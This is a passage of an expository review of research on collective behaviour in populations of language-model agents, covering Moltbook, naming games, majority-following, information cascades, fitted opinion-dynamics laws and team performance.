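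An agent might also post irregularly because it found little to respond to, so the method needs an independent check. Li uses a 44-hour shutdown in early February as that check, but gives two incompatible accounts of what happened afterward. Li writes in one passage that autonomous agents were slow to return because their owners had to log them in again, and in another that they returned early because they needed no such help. The classification is therefore uncertain, but the general finding of heavy human involvement doesn't depend on it.

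Li also traced six themes that had attracted press attention, including a crustacean religion and manifestos against humanity. None began with a clearly autonomous account. Agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from the platform's own instructions, which suggested posts about helping "your human". Four accounts produced almost a third of all comments in the early data, nearly all on one day and apparently from a script. One person might have been behind all four, so a researcher could have mistaken that person's activity for the behaviour of a crowd.

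*Form Without Function* (2026) attributes the agents' posting volume, comment rates and spam to their instructions, because all three changed overnight when the platform changed its hard rules. It attributes their flattering tone and uniform vocabulary, which stayed the same, to the models. Neither explanation requires the agents to influence one another. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, likewise find limited evidence of autonomy on Moltbook and argue that no system yet counts as a full society of agents.

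### A theory of their own?

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, argue that groups of language-model agents need new theory. Researchers had mostly used reinforcement learning to study how groups of artificial agents learn, and those agents typically start with no knowledge. Language-model agents start with a great deal of knowledge, including *social priors*, or implicit assumptions about how others behave. They also adapt to the text they are given, without any change to the underlying model.

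Ferrarotti and colleagues compare this with an old debate in psychology over whether a person's character or situation better explains their behaviour. Their *interactionist* answer is to study how the two combine. They want researchers to run experiments that establish cause and effect, measure how information spreads between agents, and develop a sociology of machines that doesn't assume machines behave like people.

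They write the general case as an equation:

h_i(t + 1) = f_i(e_i, d_i)

where h_i is the internal state of agent i, e_i is what it observes in its environment, and d_i is the information it receives from the others, which depends on all their previous states. This equation is too general to support their case, because the neurons in Hopfield's memory network satisfy it too. Their argument depends on what pretraining puts into the function f_i.

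In the naming game, for example, the agents' prior preference for A decided the outcome when they could choose from the whole alphabet. When they could choose only Q or M, their first choices were nearly even, and the histories they created for each other mattered more. (Baronchelli is an author of both papers, so this isn't independent support.) But explaining the result took new measurements more than a new theory. Flint Ashery and colleagues used a table of responses and ordinary feedback, much as Granovetter used thresholds to explain riots.

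The case for new theory is stronger when agents exchange free text. An agent that remembers five interactions with two possible names has 4^5 = 1,024 possible full memories, so an experimenter can test them all. Nobody can list all the messages that a Moltbook agent might read, so a useful theory would have to specify which differences between messages matter. Ferrarotti and colleagues offer a research programme for finding this out, but they don't yet offer such a theory.

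### One bias in many copies

A simpler explanation is that apparent emergence is often just a bias that all copies of a model share. If 1,000 copies each prefer the letter A, they will agree on A without communicating. The uniform vocabulary on Moltbook may have a similar cause.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) proposes a related explanation for the naming game. Models are trained on the scientific literature on coordination games, so they may be repeating the outcome it describes. When Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, most recognised a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice, and many predicted that the game would end in agreement. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation's code makes agreement trivial by building in a tendency to keep the last successful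 name.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that, to each model, the game appeared to have only one opponent. If every pair kept the first name that worked, different pairs would settle on different names. A memorised outcome also wouldn't explain why committed agents can overturn a convention, or why Llama 3.1 abandons the name Q by itself.

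The reply is convincing about which name wins, because neither the rules of the game nor general knowledge of coordination favours M over Q. It is less convincing about why the agents agree at all, since knowing to repeat a successful choice probably helps them do so. But recognition can't be the whole explanation, because some pairs of words never led to agreement in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), which simulated populations from the recorded responses of four models.

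But the reply doesn't rule out a shared bias. Every copy of Llama 3.1 has the same lopsided reaction to certain histories, and that reaction pushes the group towards M. It is still unclear how much the interaction adds.

An experimenter could test whether the shared bias is enough to explain the unanimity by giving single agents random replies in place of a partner's real ones. If the agents still nearly always ended up on M, the bias would be enough. If they only leaned towards M, the unanimity would have to come from agents reacting to each other. The 56.3 per cent at the third interaction suggests a lean, but a proper control would run for as long as the groups did. On a platform like Moltbook, the equivalent would be to show agents a feed of old posts that never responds to them.

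In many studies described as multi-agent, the agents don't interact. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticises drawing conclusions about herd behaviour from experiments that tell a single agent that ten others chose A. Such an experiment measures how one agent responds to what it is told about others, but no agent's choice affects any other agent.

Mixing models is another useful control, because different models are less likely to share a bias. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models from seven families in naming games and found that groups still agreed, settling on the stronger model's choice of name. Larger models stuck more firmly to the majority choice in their memory. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of newly coined Korean words, found a shared name in 31 of 32 sessions with four different models, though it counted a name as shared if only two agents reported it. Two of the models proposed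 25 of the 31 names. So agreement doesn't require identical copies, but one model's bias can still determine what a mixed group agrees on.

Experimenters should also change details that shouldn't matter. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conversable Complexity* that a result counts as emergent only if it persists after such changes. Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with random strings and rewrote the prompt in two other styles, and collective bias still appeared in Llama 3 groups.

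Finally, the experimenter has to repeat the experiment with the whole group, since 24 agents that have influenced each other are closer to one observation than to 24. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) ran the same agents in several separate worlds and calculated how often the same pairs would form by chance. Some pairs formed more often than chance or the agents' individual sociability could explain. This is good evidence of a stable pattern, but it could still come from how particular personas respond to each other, which is again a property of the model in context.

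### Are these groups complex systems?

Groups of language-model agents are clearly complex systems by the loosest definitions of the 1990s. All of them have many interacting parts, although 24 copies that differ only in their memories may not meet Rind's requirement of many *different* parts. The naming-game groups also meet Bar-Yam's requirement, because nobody could simply infer a group's unanimous choice of M from agents that chose evenly. They fit the chemists' definition too, since one committed agent in 48 can change the outcome.

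These criteria are easy to meet. *Same Method, Different Task* notes that emergence is easy to produce, since even the Game of Life has it. Goldenfeld and Kadanoff's standard for complexity is structure with variations, and a group in which every agent says M fits that standard less well than it did before the agents agreed. Moltbook has communities and a network, but its structure varies less than Reddit's. Nobody has shown that any of these groups is at the edge of chaos.

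Arthur's definition fits the naming game well because the agents react to a pattern their own choices create. Holland's stricter idea doesn't fit, because it requires agents to change their rules, and the naming-game agents' probability of choosing M stays fixed for any given memory. Willis and colleagues also use fixed strategies, but their simulated users adapt by switching to new ones.

Moltbook agents may adapt in Holland's sense when they update their own memory files. But often an agent's owner edits the files after seeing how a post did. The component that adapts is then the agent together with its owner, so a test of the agent alone would leave out the owner's role.

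## Can tests of a single agent predict what a group will do?

Granovetter had to assume his rioters' thresholds, because nobody can put the same person in the same crowd 200 times and change the number of rioters each time. An experimenter can easily do this with a language-model agent by describing a situation in a prompt, recording the answer and starting again with an agent that remembers nothing of the last attempt. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, point out that people may also act differently in a laboratory than outside it, whereas an agent that gets the same prompt behaves the same way in a test as in a group.

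Bar-Yam's advice to study parts in context is therefore unusually practical for AI agents. Testing an agent in context gives its *response function*, the probability that it acts in a given way depending on what it sees others do. It is hard to decide how much of what the agent sees to include in this function.

### Groups in which everyone sees the same thing

In the simplest case, every agent in the group sees all the others. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions, "k" or "z". A program repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the others' opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory and was not shown its own opinion.

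Let x be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, so that x = 0.2 when the group splits 60 to 40. For nine of ten models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

P(x) = ½ [tanh(βx) + 1]

where β, the *majority force*, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. This is the mean-field equation for a magnet, and it suits these agents for the same reason that a mean-field model suited Huberman and Hogg's programs: each one responds to the whole group.

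Suppose 60 per cent of the group holds the first opinion. If β is 0.5, an agent chooses that opinion 55 per cent of the time, so the majority shrinks. If β is 3, the agent chooses it 77 per cent of the time, and the majority grows. The boundary is at β = 1. Complete agreement takes more, because even an agent that sees unanimity picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents would then have about N e^(−2β) dissenters, which is less than one only if

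β > ½ ln N

This means a β of about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

De Marzo and colleagues found that β usually fell as the group grew. Groups of Llama 3 70B agents could not reach full agreement in a reasonable time if they had more than about 30 members. The limit was about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000, the largest group they tried. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about the 2026 journal version, compares these limits with the 150 to 200 people someone can socialise with when there are no rigid rules. The comparison is loose because socialising with 150 people is a very different task from agreeing on a letter.

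These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the decline may not apply to newer ones. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even a slight majority at every group size. GPT-4o's majority force did decline, but not when the prompt also stated how many agents held each opinion. Itkin concludes that the older models had trouble reading long lists.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major drop in performance on simple counting tasks. In one check, Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, and it did equally well at every group size. If it was reading the same long lists, it could identify the majority without always following it. Whatever the reason, adding a count to the list changed the response, so a test has to present information in the same form as the group will.

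### Groups that get stuck

Agents usually do have preferences between opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of meaningful opinions, from cats and dogs to gun ownership and gun control. They added a second number, h, for the agent's bias:

P(x) = ½ {tanh[β(x + h)] + 1}

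A positive h favours the first opinion. β and h together predict whether a group can get stuck with the opinion its members like less.

For example, if β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent that sees an even split chooses the first opinion 69 per cent of the time. But a large group that starts with 95 per cent holding the second opinion settles at about 94 per cent. If h is 0.4, the same group gradually moves to the first opinion. In theory, the boundary between these two outcomes for β = 2 is h = 0.27. De Marzo and colleagues tested such predictions on 20 pairs of opinions for each model, in groups that started with 95 per cent holding the less favoured opinion. The calculated boundary separated the groups that kept that opinion from those that moved to the favoured one.

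So past events can affect these groups even though their agents have no memory. In one experiment, 35 agents that never changed their opinion joined 50 ordinary agents, copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B. They moved the group to the opinion it would not have reached from an even split, and the group kept that opinion after they left. De Marzo and colleagues call this "collective misalignment". The term is a little misleading, because it means only that the group departed from its usual choice, whether or not that choice was good.

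### Groups whose members meet in pairs

In the naming game, an agent meets one partner at a time, so its context is its memory of past meetings. With two names and a memory of up to five meetings, there are 1,365 possible memories, 1,024 of five meetings and 341 of fewer. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extracted the probability of each name given each memory, for four models and eleven pairs of names. They then simulated groups by looking up these probabilities, which allowed far larger groups than querying the language model at every step. The results of the two methods agreed closely.

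The same agents gave different results in groups of different sizes. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60 per cent of runs with 3 agents, 72 per cent with 10, 98 per cent with 100 and practically all with 1,000. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay", so anyone who tested only smaller groups would have predicted the wrong word for larger ones.

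Chance explains much of this. A lucky run of early meetings can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large one such accidents average out and the group follows its underlying drift, the direction it tends to move on average. Flint and colleagues calculated this drift with mean-field theory. For Llama groups choosing between "less" and "more", they found that agreement on either word was unstable, which explains why large groups failed to agree. The group size at which the winning word became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

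Larger groups therefore became more predictable in the naming game, but often stopped agreeing in the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues. This is probably because each agent in the naming game sees one partner's choice, while each agent in the other experiment sees a list that gets longer as the group grows.

A much smaller table may sometimes be enough. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* reduces an agent's behaviour to two measured rates and uses them to explain a group's tendency to agree. In groups of 50 to 150 agents, the time to agreement also depended on *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, so tests need to use the same temperature as the group.

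### Sharing posts on a network

In all these experiments, one response function worked for every agent because all the agents faced the same kind of situation. On a social network, though, one agent may have three contacts and another 150. Baumann and Starnini note that *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, which places naming-game agents on networks, assumes that an agent's position doesn't affect its response. They checked whether a similar assumption holds for *information cascades*, in which a post spreads because agents share it after their contacts do.

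Each group had 1,000 agents, all running mistral:7b, a small open model. Two of the three kinds of network had links placed at random, one with an average of two contacts per agent and the other with five. The third kind had an average of about six, but 71 per cent of agents had three to five contacts, while a few hubs had more than 100.

The prompt described the agent as a social media user trying to maximise engagement. It included a post, stated how many of the peers the agent followed supported it, and asked for a yes or no answer on whether to share it. A cascade began with some randomly chosen agents that had already shared the post. The program then prompted every agent with at least one contact that had shared it, and prompted the agent again whenever another contact shared it. Agents could not take back a share, and the cascade ended when a round produced no new sharers.

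Separately, Baumann and Starnini measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares when m of its k contacts have shared. They made 200 queries for each combination of post, m and k, at 147 values of k up to 155. This took about two million queries per post. (If the model declined to take a position five times in a row, the program tossed a coin for it. An agent in real use that declined would probably share nothing.)

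Neither the fraction nor the number of contacts that had shared a post was enough on its own to predict whether an agent would share it. An agent that saw 2 of 10 contacts share a post shared it with a probability of at most 0.01, while one that saw 20 of 100 share it did so with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The number of sharers needed for an even chance of sharing was about 6 for agents with 20 contacts and about 12 to 18 for agents with 152.

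The post had the largest effect on agents with few contacts. The last three columns below show the share of agents that must start a cascade for it to reach half the network, calculated from the measured responses.

| Post | Chance of sharing if 1 of 2 contacts has | If 1 of 3 has | Starters needed, average of 2 contacts | Average of 5 contacts | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 41% | 20% | 21% | 10% | 6% |
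| "Migration must be stopped." | 4% | 2% | Over 30% | 21% | 13% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 69% | 23% | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 100% | 82% | 2% | 6% | 4% |

The gun post needed the fewest starters on the sparsest network, where the other posts needed the most. Most agents there have few contacts, and one contact sharing the gun post was usually enough to persuade an agent to share it too. Early in a cascade, each new sharer of the gun post persuaded an average of 0.79 others to share it, compared with at most 0.33 for any other post. A tiny start can set off a global cascade if this average is above 1. At 0.79, the gun post needed only 1.6 per cent of agents as starters to reach about 73 per cent.

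### From one decision to a cascade

An agent may get several chances to share, so f alone doesn't give the probability that it ends up sharing. If m contacts eventually share, the agent has decided once after each of them, unless it shared earlier. The probability that it has shared by then is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

Suppose an agent's probability of sharing is 0.1 after one contact shares, 0.2 after a second and 0.4 after a third. The probability that it declines all three times is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432, so F, the probability that it shares at least once, is 0.568. Even a small probability at each exposure can make sharing likely over many exposures. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of sharing at each of 20 exposures has a 64 per cent chance of sharing at some point.

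Mean-field theory calculates the cascade size from F by repeatedly updating an estimate of how likely the agent at the end of a randomly chosen link is to share. The first estimate is the fraction of agents that started the cascade. Each estimate gives the chance that none, one, two or more of that agent's other contacts share, and F gives the chance that the agent shares in each case. Averaging over agents with different numbers of contacts gives the next estimate. Well-connected agents count for more in this average because they are at the end of more links. Once the estimate stops changing, a similar average over all agents gives the final cascade size.

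Suppose every agent has three contacts and the probabilities above, and 10 per cent of agents start the cascade. The first three guesses are 10, 11.9 and 12.2 per cent, and later ones settle at about 12.3 per cent. The cascade ends with about 13.7 per cent of agents sharing. At a tipping point, the guesses settle much higher if slightly more agents start the cascade.

Baumann and Starnini also simulated cascades by replacing each query with a random draw from the measured f. The predictions from both methods closely matched the behavior of the groups of language-model agents, including their tipping points. The match was worst for the police post, which spread slightly earlier than predicted. Each measured probability has a sampling error of up to 3.5 percentage points, and such errors matter most near a tipping point.

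### Leaving out the number of contacts

To find out what happens when a test ignores the number of contacts, Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured responses into a single curve that depended only on the fraction of contacts sharing. On the network with hubs, the resulting forecasts of final cascade size were off by an average of 17 to 38 per cent of all agents across different starting shares, depending on the post.

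These errors come partly from how they took the average. The average gave equal weight to every number of contacts from 1 to 155, so the responses of agents with ten or more contacts made up 94 per cent of it, although only 11 per cent of agents had that many. Weighting each response by how many agents it applies to is more sensible and reduces the errors on this network to between 0.08 and 0.15. But on the random network with five contacts per agent, this weighting raised the errors for the police and gun posts, and none of the averages they tried was reliable.

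Measuring agents in one large group was usually worse. The researchers gave every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts, which is roughly what a test where everyone sees everyone would measure. Even the smallest start then set off a global cascade on every network if agents responded to the fraction of their contacts sharing the post, but the post hardly spread if they responded to the number.

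Multiplying the simpler test's forecast by a correction factor doesn't work, because the errors go in both directions. The equal-weight average overestimated the spread of the migration and police posts on all three networks. For the gun post on the sparsest network, it underestimated the cascade by up to half of all agents, because it hid how readily agents with three contacts respond to one sharer. Even errors in the same direction differed in size by a factor of about two between posts on the same network, although agents' responses to those posts depended about equally strongly on the number of contacts.

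The number of contacts doesn't affect the error from averaging if every agent has the same number. In a further test, Baumann and Starnini started with networks in which every agent had seven contacts, then moved links to make the numbers more unequal while keeping the average at seven. The error was zero at first and rose to between 0.17 and 0.30.

Itkin found a similar pattern in populations simulated from the responses of models made by five companies. If all agents react to the same figure, such as an inflation rate, one average agent can stand in for them all, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so a population 100 times as large has a tenth of the error. If separate communities see different figures, the error stops shrinking, however many agents are added. This held for 12 of the 13 sets of responses.

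### Agents that remember, learn and talk

Baumann and Starnini expected their forecasts to agree with the full simulations. Each decision depended only on the post, the number of contacts and the number sharing, and they had measured the response to all three, so replacing an agent with a table of its own answers should change almost nothing. The agreement is good evidence that the mean-field calculation works on these networks, but weak evidence that groups of more capable agents are predictable. They used only one model, one prompt and four posts, and did not test whether rewording the gun post would change its unusual results.

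The formula for repeated exposure assumes that each decision is independent of the last, so it would not hold for an agent that remembers its decisions. If the agent with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 remembered declining and always stuck to that decision, its chance of sharing after three exposures would fall from 0.568 to 0.1. A test without memory would not show this effect, so the experimenter would have to measure the agent's response to each history as well as to each number of sharers.

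The number of histories grows quickly. The 1,365 possible memories in the naming game become about 1.4 million if agents remember ten meetings instead of five, or about 10 billion if they still remember five but choose from ten names instead of two. Some details of a history may not matter, though. Itkin measured how DeepSeek changed its stated attitude after a series of interactions. Earlier interactions together had 47 per cent as much influence as the current one, and nearly all of that came from the most recent few. A short summary of the past might be enough for an agent like this.

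Learning is harder to deal with, because measured responses go out of date as the agent changes its own rules. Experimenters would have to measure how each kind of experience changes the agent's later responses, or repeat the tests often enough to keep up with those changes.

When agents converse freely, nobody can list their possible messages in advance, as was also the case on Moltbook. Flint and colleagues tested a limited form of conversation in which naming-game agents gave short reasons for their choices. Larger groups were still more predictable, but the experiment did not establish whether groups would still overturn their members' preferences. Baumann and Starnini cite evidence that the arguments in a message can influence an agent more than the sender's identity, so counting who said what would not be enough to predict what the group will do.

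Even for simple agents, the forecast requires knowing how many contacts each agent has. Real networks are seldom fully known, and they change as accounts join and leave. If an agent's contacts also follow one another, the mean-field calculation becomes less accurate, because it treats their decisions as independent. Hubs also take many queries to test. At 200 queries for each possible number of sharers, a hub with 10,000 contacts would need two million. Testing only some of these numbers and estimating the rest would take far fewer queries, but nobody yet knows whether the responses are regular enough for that.

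Baumann and Starnini suggest adding details such as a persona or a history to the measurement, one at a time, until the forecast matches a full simulation. This would show which details matter for a given kind of agent. It also requires running the whole group at least once to check the forecast.

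## Can a model fitted to observed groups predict new ones?

If researchers have to run groups anyway to check a forecast, they could also use runs to make one. They can watch many groups interact, find a short rule that describes how the members change, and apply it to groups that weren't used to fit it. They then don't have to test an agent in every situation it might meet, but the rule may describe only the groups it was fitted to.

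El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, tried this with about 10,000 simulated groups.

### Eight rounds of argument

In the main experiment, each group had 32 agents all running the same model (GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B or Llama-3.1-8B). Each group discussed one question with two possible answers. Forty questions were competition mathematics problems, each with the right answer and a plausible wrong one. The other 20 were political statements to agree or disagree with, such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy". In the mathematics groups, each agent had the worked solution to a different problem as its expertise. In the political groups, each agent spoke for a different person, based on a short profile in the prompt.

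A network determined who exchanged messages, and each tie was either friendly or unfriendly. The prompt listed messages from friendly contacts as coming from sources the agent tends to agree with, and the rest as coming from sources it tends to disagree with. The agents first answered a question alone. Then, in each of eight rounds, they sent their contacts two sentences with their answer and a reason, read the messages they received and answered again. With four models, 60 questions, ten networks and four repeats, there were 9,600 groups.

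El and colleagues kept only the questions on which agents' answers varied most, because interaction can't change much if every agent always gives the same answer. They also told the agents to answer immediately, without reasoning. The results therefore describe immediate answers to questions that divide the agents. Groups that could work through the mathematics might behave quite differently.

### One agent's next opinion

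Write s = +1 for one answer and s = −1 for the other. In the simplest version of the law, the probability that an agent chooses +1 in the next round is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)), with h = β × (sum of J s over the agent's contacts) + g

where J is +1 for a friendly tie and −1 for an unfriendly one, β is the strength of social influence, and g is the agent's own leaning on the question. This is the Ising model of a magnet with opinions in place of spins.

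A single β assumes that an unfriendly contact pushes an agent away exactly as hard as a friendly one pulls it closer. With that assumption, the forecasts for some models were hardly better than chance. El and colleagues therefore used three couplings:

h = β₀ × (sum of all contacts' opinions) + β₊ × (sum of friendly contacts' opinions) − β₋ × (sum of unfriendly contacts' opinions) + g

Here β₀ is the pull of any contact at all, so a friendly contact has a total weight of β₀ + β₊ and an unfriendly one has β₀ − β₋. (Two couplings would give the same forecasts, since only these two totals matter.)

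Take invented values of β₀ = 0.4, β₊ = 0.8 and β₋ = 0.6. A friendly contact then has a weight of 1.2 and an unfriendly one −0.2. Suppose an agent leans against a statement, with g = −0.5, so that without any contacts it would agree 38 per cent of the time. It has three friendly contacts, two who agree and one who disagrees, and one unfriendly contact who disagrees. So

h = 1.2 + 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.9

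and the agent agrees with a probability of 71 per cent. If one of the two friendly supporters changes its mind, the probability drops to 18 per cent. If the unfriendly contact changes its mind instead, it drops only to 62 per cent.

The leaning g also comes from a fitted formula, which uses numerical summaries of the agent's profile and the question, so the law can make forecasts for questions that were not used to fit it. The law has 19 adjustable parameters, 16 of them in the formula for g.

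### How accurate the forecasts were

Agents seldom changed their minds, so always predicting "same as last round" is right about 86 per cent of the time for Llama's political groups. El and colleagues therefore used *balanced accuracy* instead of plain accuracy. They sorted the cases into four kinds, according to whether the agent changed its answer and which answer it ended up with, and averaged the accuracy over the four. Copying the last answer then scores 50 per cent, as does always predicting the more common answer.

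The law was fitted on half of the questions and eight random networks. The table gives its balanced accuracy on the other half of the questions and on random networks left out of the fitting. The "group average" rule is a mean-field version of the law that ignores the network. The "no change" rule predicts that everyone keeps their first answer.

| Groups | Fitted law, next round | Fitted law, whole run | Group average, whole run | No change, whole run |
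|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, political | 86.3% | 77.2% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| Gemma, political | 75.1% | 66.8% | 65.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen, political | 78.8% | 69.2% | 65.5% | 65.1% |
| Llama, political | 80.8% | 69.5% | 57.4% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | 85.0% | 65.9% | 55.5% | 55.0% |
| Gemma, mathematics | 80.8% | 68.4% | 68.3% | 62.2% |
| Qwen, mathematics | 85.2% | 64.2% | 61.1% | 53.2% |
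| Llama, mathematics | 76.4% | 60.8% | 60.5% | 56.8% |

A forecast of the next round starts from everyone's real opinions in the current round, but a forecast of a whole run starts from only the first answers and feeds each prediction into the next, so errors build up. Much of the law's advantage disappears as a result. On mathematics, knowing the network barely improved the forecasts for Gemma and Llama.

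Whether the three-coupling law beats simpler rules also depends on the score. On plain accuracy over whole runs, at least one simpler rule beats it for every model except GPT-4o-mini. For Llama's political groups, always predicting the more common answer is right 87 per cent of the time, against 81 per cent for the law. A variant of the law in which agents update at random times narrowly beats the simpler rules for Llama, but not for Gemma or Qwen. The law is best at identifying which agents will change their minds, so someone who only wants to know what a typical agent will think may not need it.

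### New networks and a larger group

El and colleagues also applied the law for GPT-4o-mini to three kinds of network it had not been fitted to: square grids, triangular grids, and networks built from a few patterns of ties. Its balanced accuracy was between 85 and 98 per cent when predicting the next round. When predicting whole runs, its balanced accuracy ranged from 60 per cent for mathematics on triangular grids to 89 per cent for politics on the patterned networks.

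This is good evidence that the law captures something about the agents and not just the networks used to fit it. But some of the new networks were probably easier to predict. For example, every tie in the grids was friendly, so predictions there didn't depend on how well the law describes unfriendly contacts.

The evidence on larger groups is weaker. El and colleagues fitted the law afresh to a mixed group of 64 agents, half using GPT-5.6-sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and tested it on the same network. It predicted the next round with a balanced accuracy of 80 to 82 per cent. This shows that the same *form* of law suits newer models and mixed groups, but not that a law fitted to 32 agents can predict the behaviour of 64. Over whole runs on mathematics, the group-average rule did better than the law, with 71 per cent against 67.

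### Conviction, truth and politics

The groups usually began with weak or mixed opinions, and their members grew more certain as they talked. To explain this, El and colleagues divided h by a "temperature", so that a higher temperature makes the fitted law noisier. In the example above, a temperature of 2 would lower the agent's 71 per cent to 61. They then ran the law at 41 temperatures and found the one at which each group's average opinion fluctuated most, which is the counterpart of a magnet's transition temperature. For all four models and both kinds of question, the average transition temperature was above 1, the temperature of the law as fitted. Below the transition, a slight majority tends to grow, as in a magnet, so the group doesn't stay undecided.

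Friendly contacts also had more weight than unfriendly ones in every case. Two opposing camps can survive if each repels the other, but the repulsion was mostly too weak for that, and the groups tended towards consensus.

On mathematics, that consensus was right more often than the groups' first answers. For every model, more groups switched from a wrong majority to a right one than the reverse. El and colleagues fitted another version of the law, with separate couplings for contacts who were currently right and currently wrong, and found that friendly contacts had more influence when they were right. The law leaves out what the messages say, so it can't explain this difference. The reasons given for correct answers may be more convincing.

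Some of the movement was unrelated to which answer was correct. The correct answers to the mathematics problems were evenly divided between the two options, but the share of Llama groups favouring one option fell from 39 to 16 per cent.

Three of the four models drifted to the right on politics. The share of groups with a right-leaning majority rose from 75 to 96 per cent for Gemma, from 52 to 67 for Qwen and from 30 to 37 for GPT-4o-mini, while Llama's stayed at about 53. This analysis used six statements where agreeing leans left and six where it leans right, so a general habit of agreeing would cancel out. But twelve statements are few, and the researchers chose them from a set they had already selected for divided answers, so the drift may reflect these statements more than the models' politics in general. GPT-4o-mini's groups started well to the left and still moved right, so one could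 not have inferred the direction of the drift from the agents' first answers.

### The same group, run again

El and colleagues ran every group four times with the same agents, network and question, so the runs differed only because of randomness in the models' answers. They sorted each run into one of five types, according to whether the group began with a clear majority and whether it kept, lost, reversed or gained one. Repeats of the same group often fell into different types.

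No forecast can reliably predict which of these outcomes will occur if the same group behaves differently from one run to the next. The mix of outcomes across groups was easier to predict. When choices were drawn at random using the law's fitted probabilities, the average error in the predicted share of groups of each type was about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics. The worst error was about 10 points. These shares were roughly right even though the law overestimated how many individual agents kept changing their minds.

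The shape of the network can sometimes determine whether a group switches sides. On one question, the group stayed on its original side in all four runs on a random network but switched in all four on a square grid. El and colleagues say this was uncommon.

El and colleagues also don't show that anyone can predict a group from agents tested alone. Their forecast for a new group starts from answers the agents gave alone, but the couplings come from watching other groups interact. In principle, an experimenter could measure the couplings by showing invented messages to single agents, since these agents remember only their instructions and the latest messages. El and colleagues didn't try this, so it is unclear whether it would give the same couplings as watching groups.

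### Older laws of opinion

Other researchers have fitted models that sociologists and statisticians first developed for people. In the *DeGroot model*, each agent's next opinion is a weighted average of the opinions around it. The *Friedkin–Johnsen model* adds stubbornness by always giving some weight to the agent's first opinion. For example, if an agent starts at 0.8, its contacts average 0.2 and its first opinion has a weight of 0.25, it moves to 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35.

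*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted both laws to discussions among five agents over 20 rounds. DeepSeek V3 agents followed them closely, but Mistral Large agents did not. Both laws average opinions, and an average can never be more extreme than the opinions that go into it. Without an extra term, neither law can therefore describe a group of mildly convinced agents becoming strongly convinced, though El and colleagues' law can.

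Fitting a model closely to past rounds is also easier than forecasting later ones. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to the first rounds of a discussion, up to round 7, and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10. The model's predictions were less accurate than its fit to the earlier rounds.

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) also points out that fitting a separate weight for every pair of agents mixes up the agents' own traits with the network they happened to be in. A large weight could mean that an agent is easily persuaded, or only that it had few contacts, so the weights can't safely be applied to another network. El and colleagues avoid this by using the same three couplings for every tie and treating the network as separate information.

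### Predicting how well a team works

People who build teams of agents usually care more about whether the team gets the job done than about the agents' opinions. In *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that designers still work by trial and error, and often can't tell whether a team did better because its members cooperated or because they used more computing power. They propose dividing the team's score by the best score a single agent can reach with the same budget. A result above 1 means working together helped.

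In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for a formula that predicts a team's score. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In *independent* teams, the members worked separately and a program combined their results. *Centralized* teams had a coordinator, *decentralized* teams debated among themselves, and *hybrid* teams had a coordinator and also debated. The revised study covers 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks.

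On average, teams did about as well as single agents, but the effect of teamwork depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, centralized teams succeeded 63 per cent of the time and single agents 35 per cent. In a planning task from the game Minecraft, the figures were 28 and 57 per cent. An analyst's work splits easily into news, company filings and operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, so giving one agent the recipe and another the inventory wastes effort.

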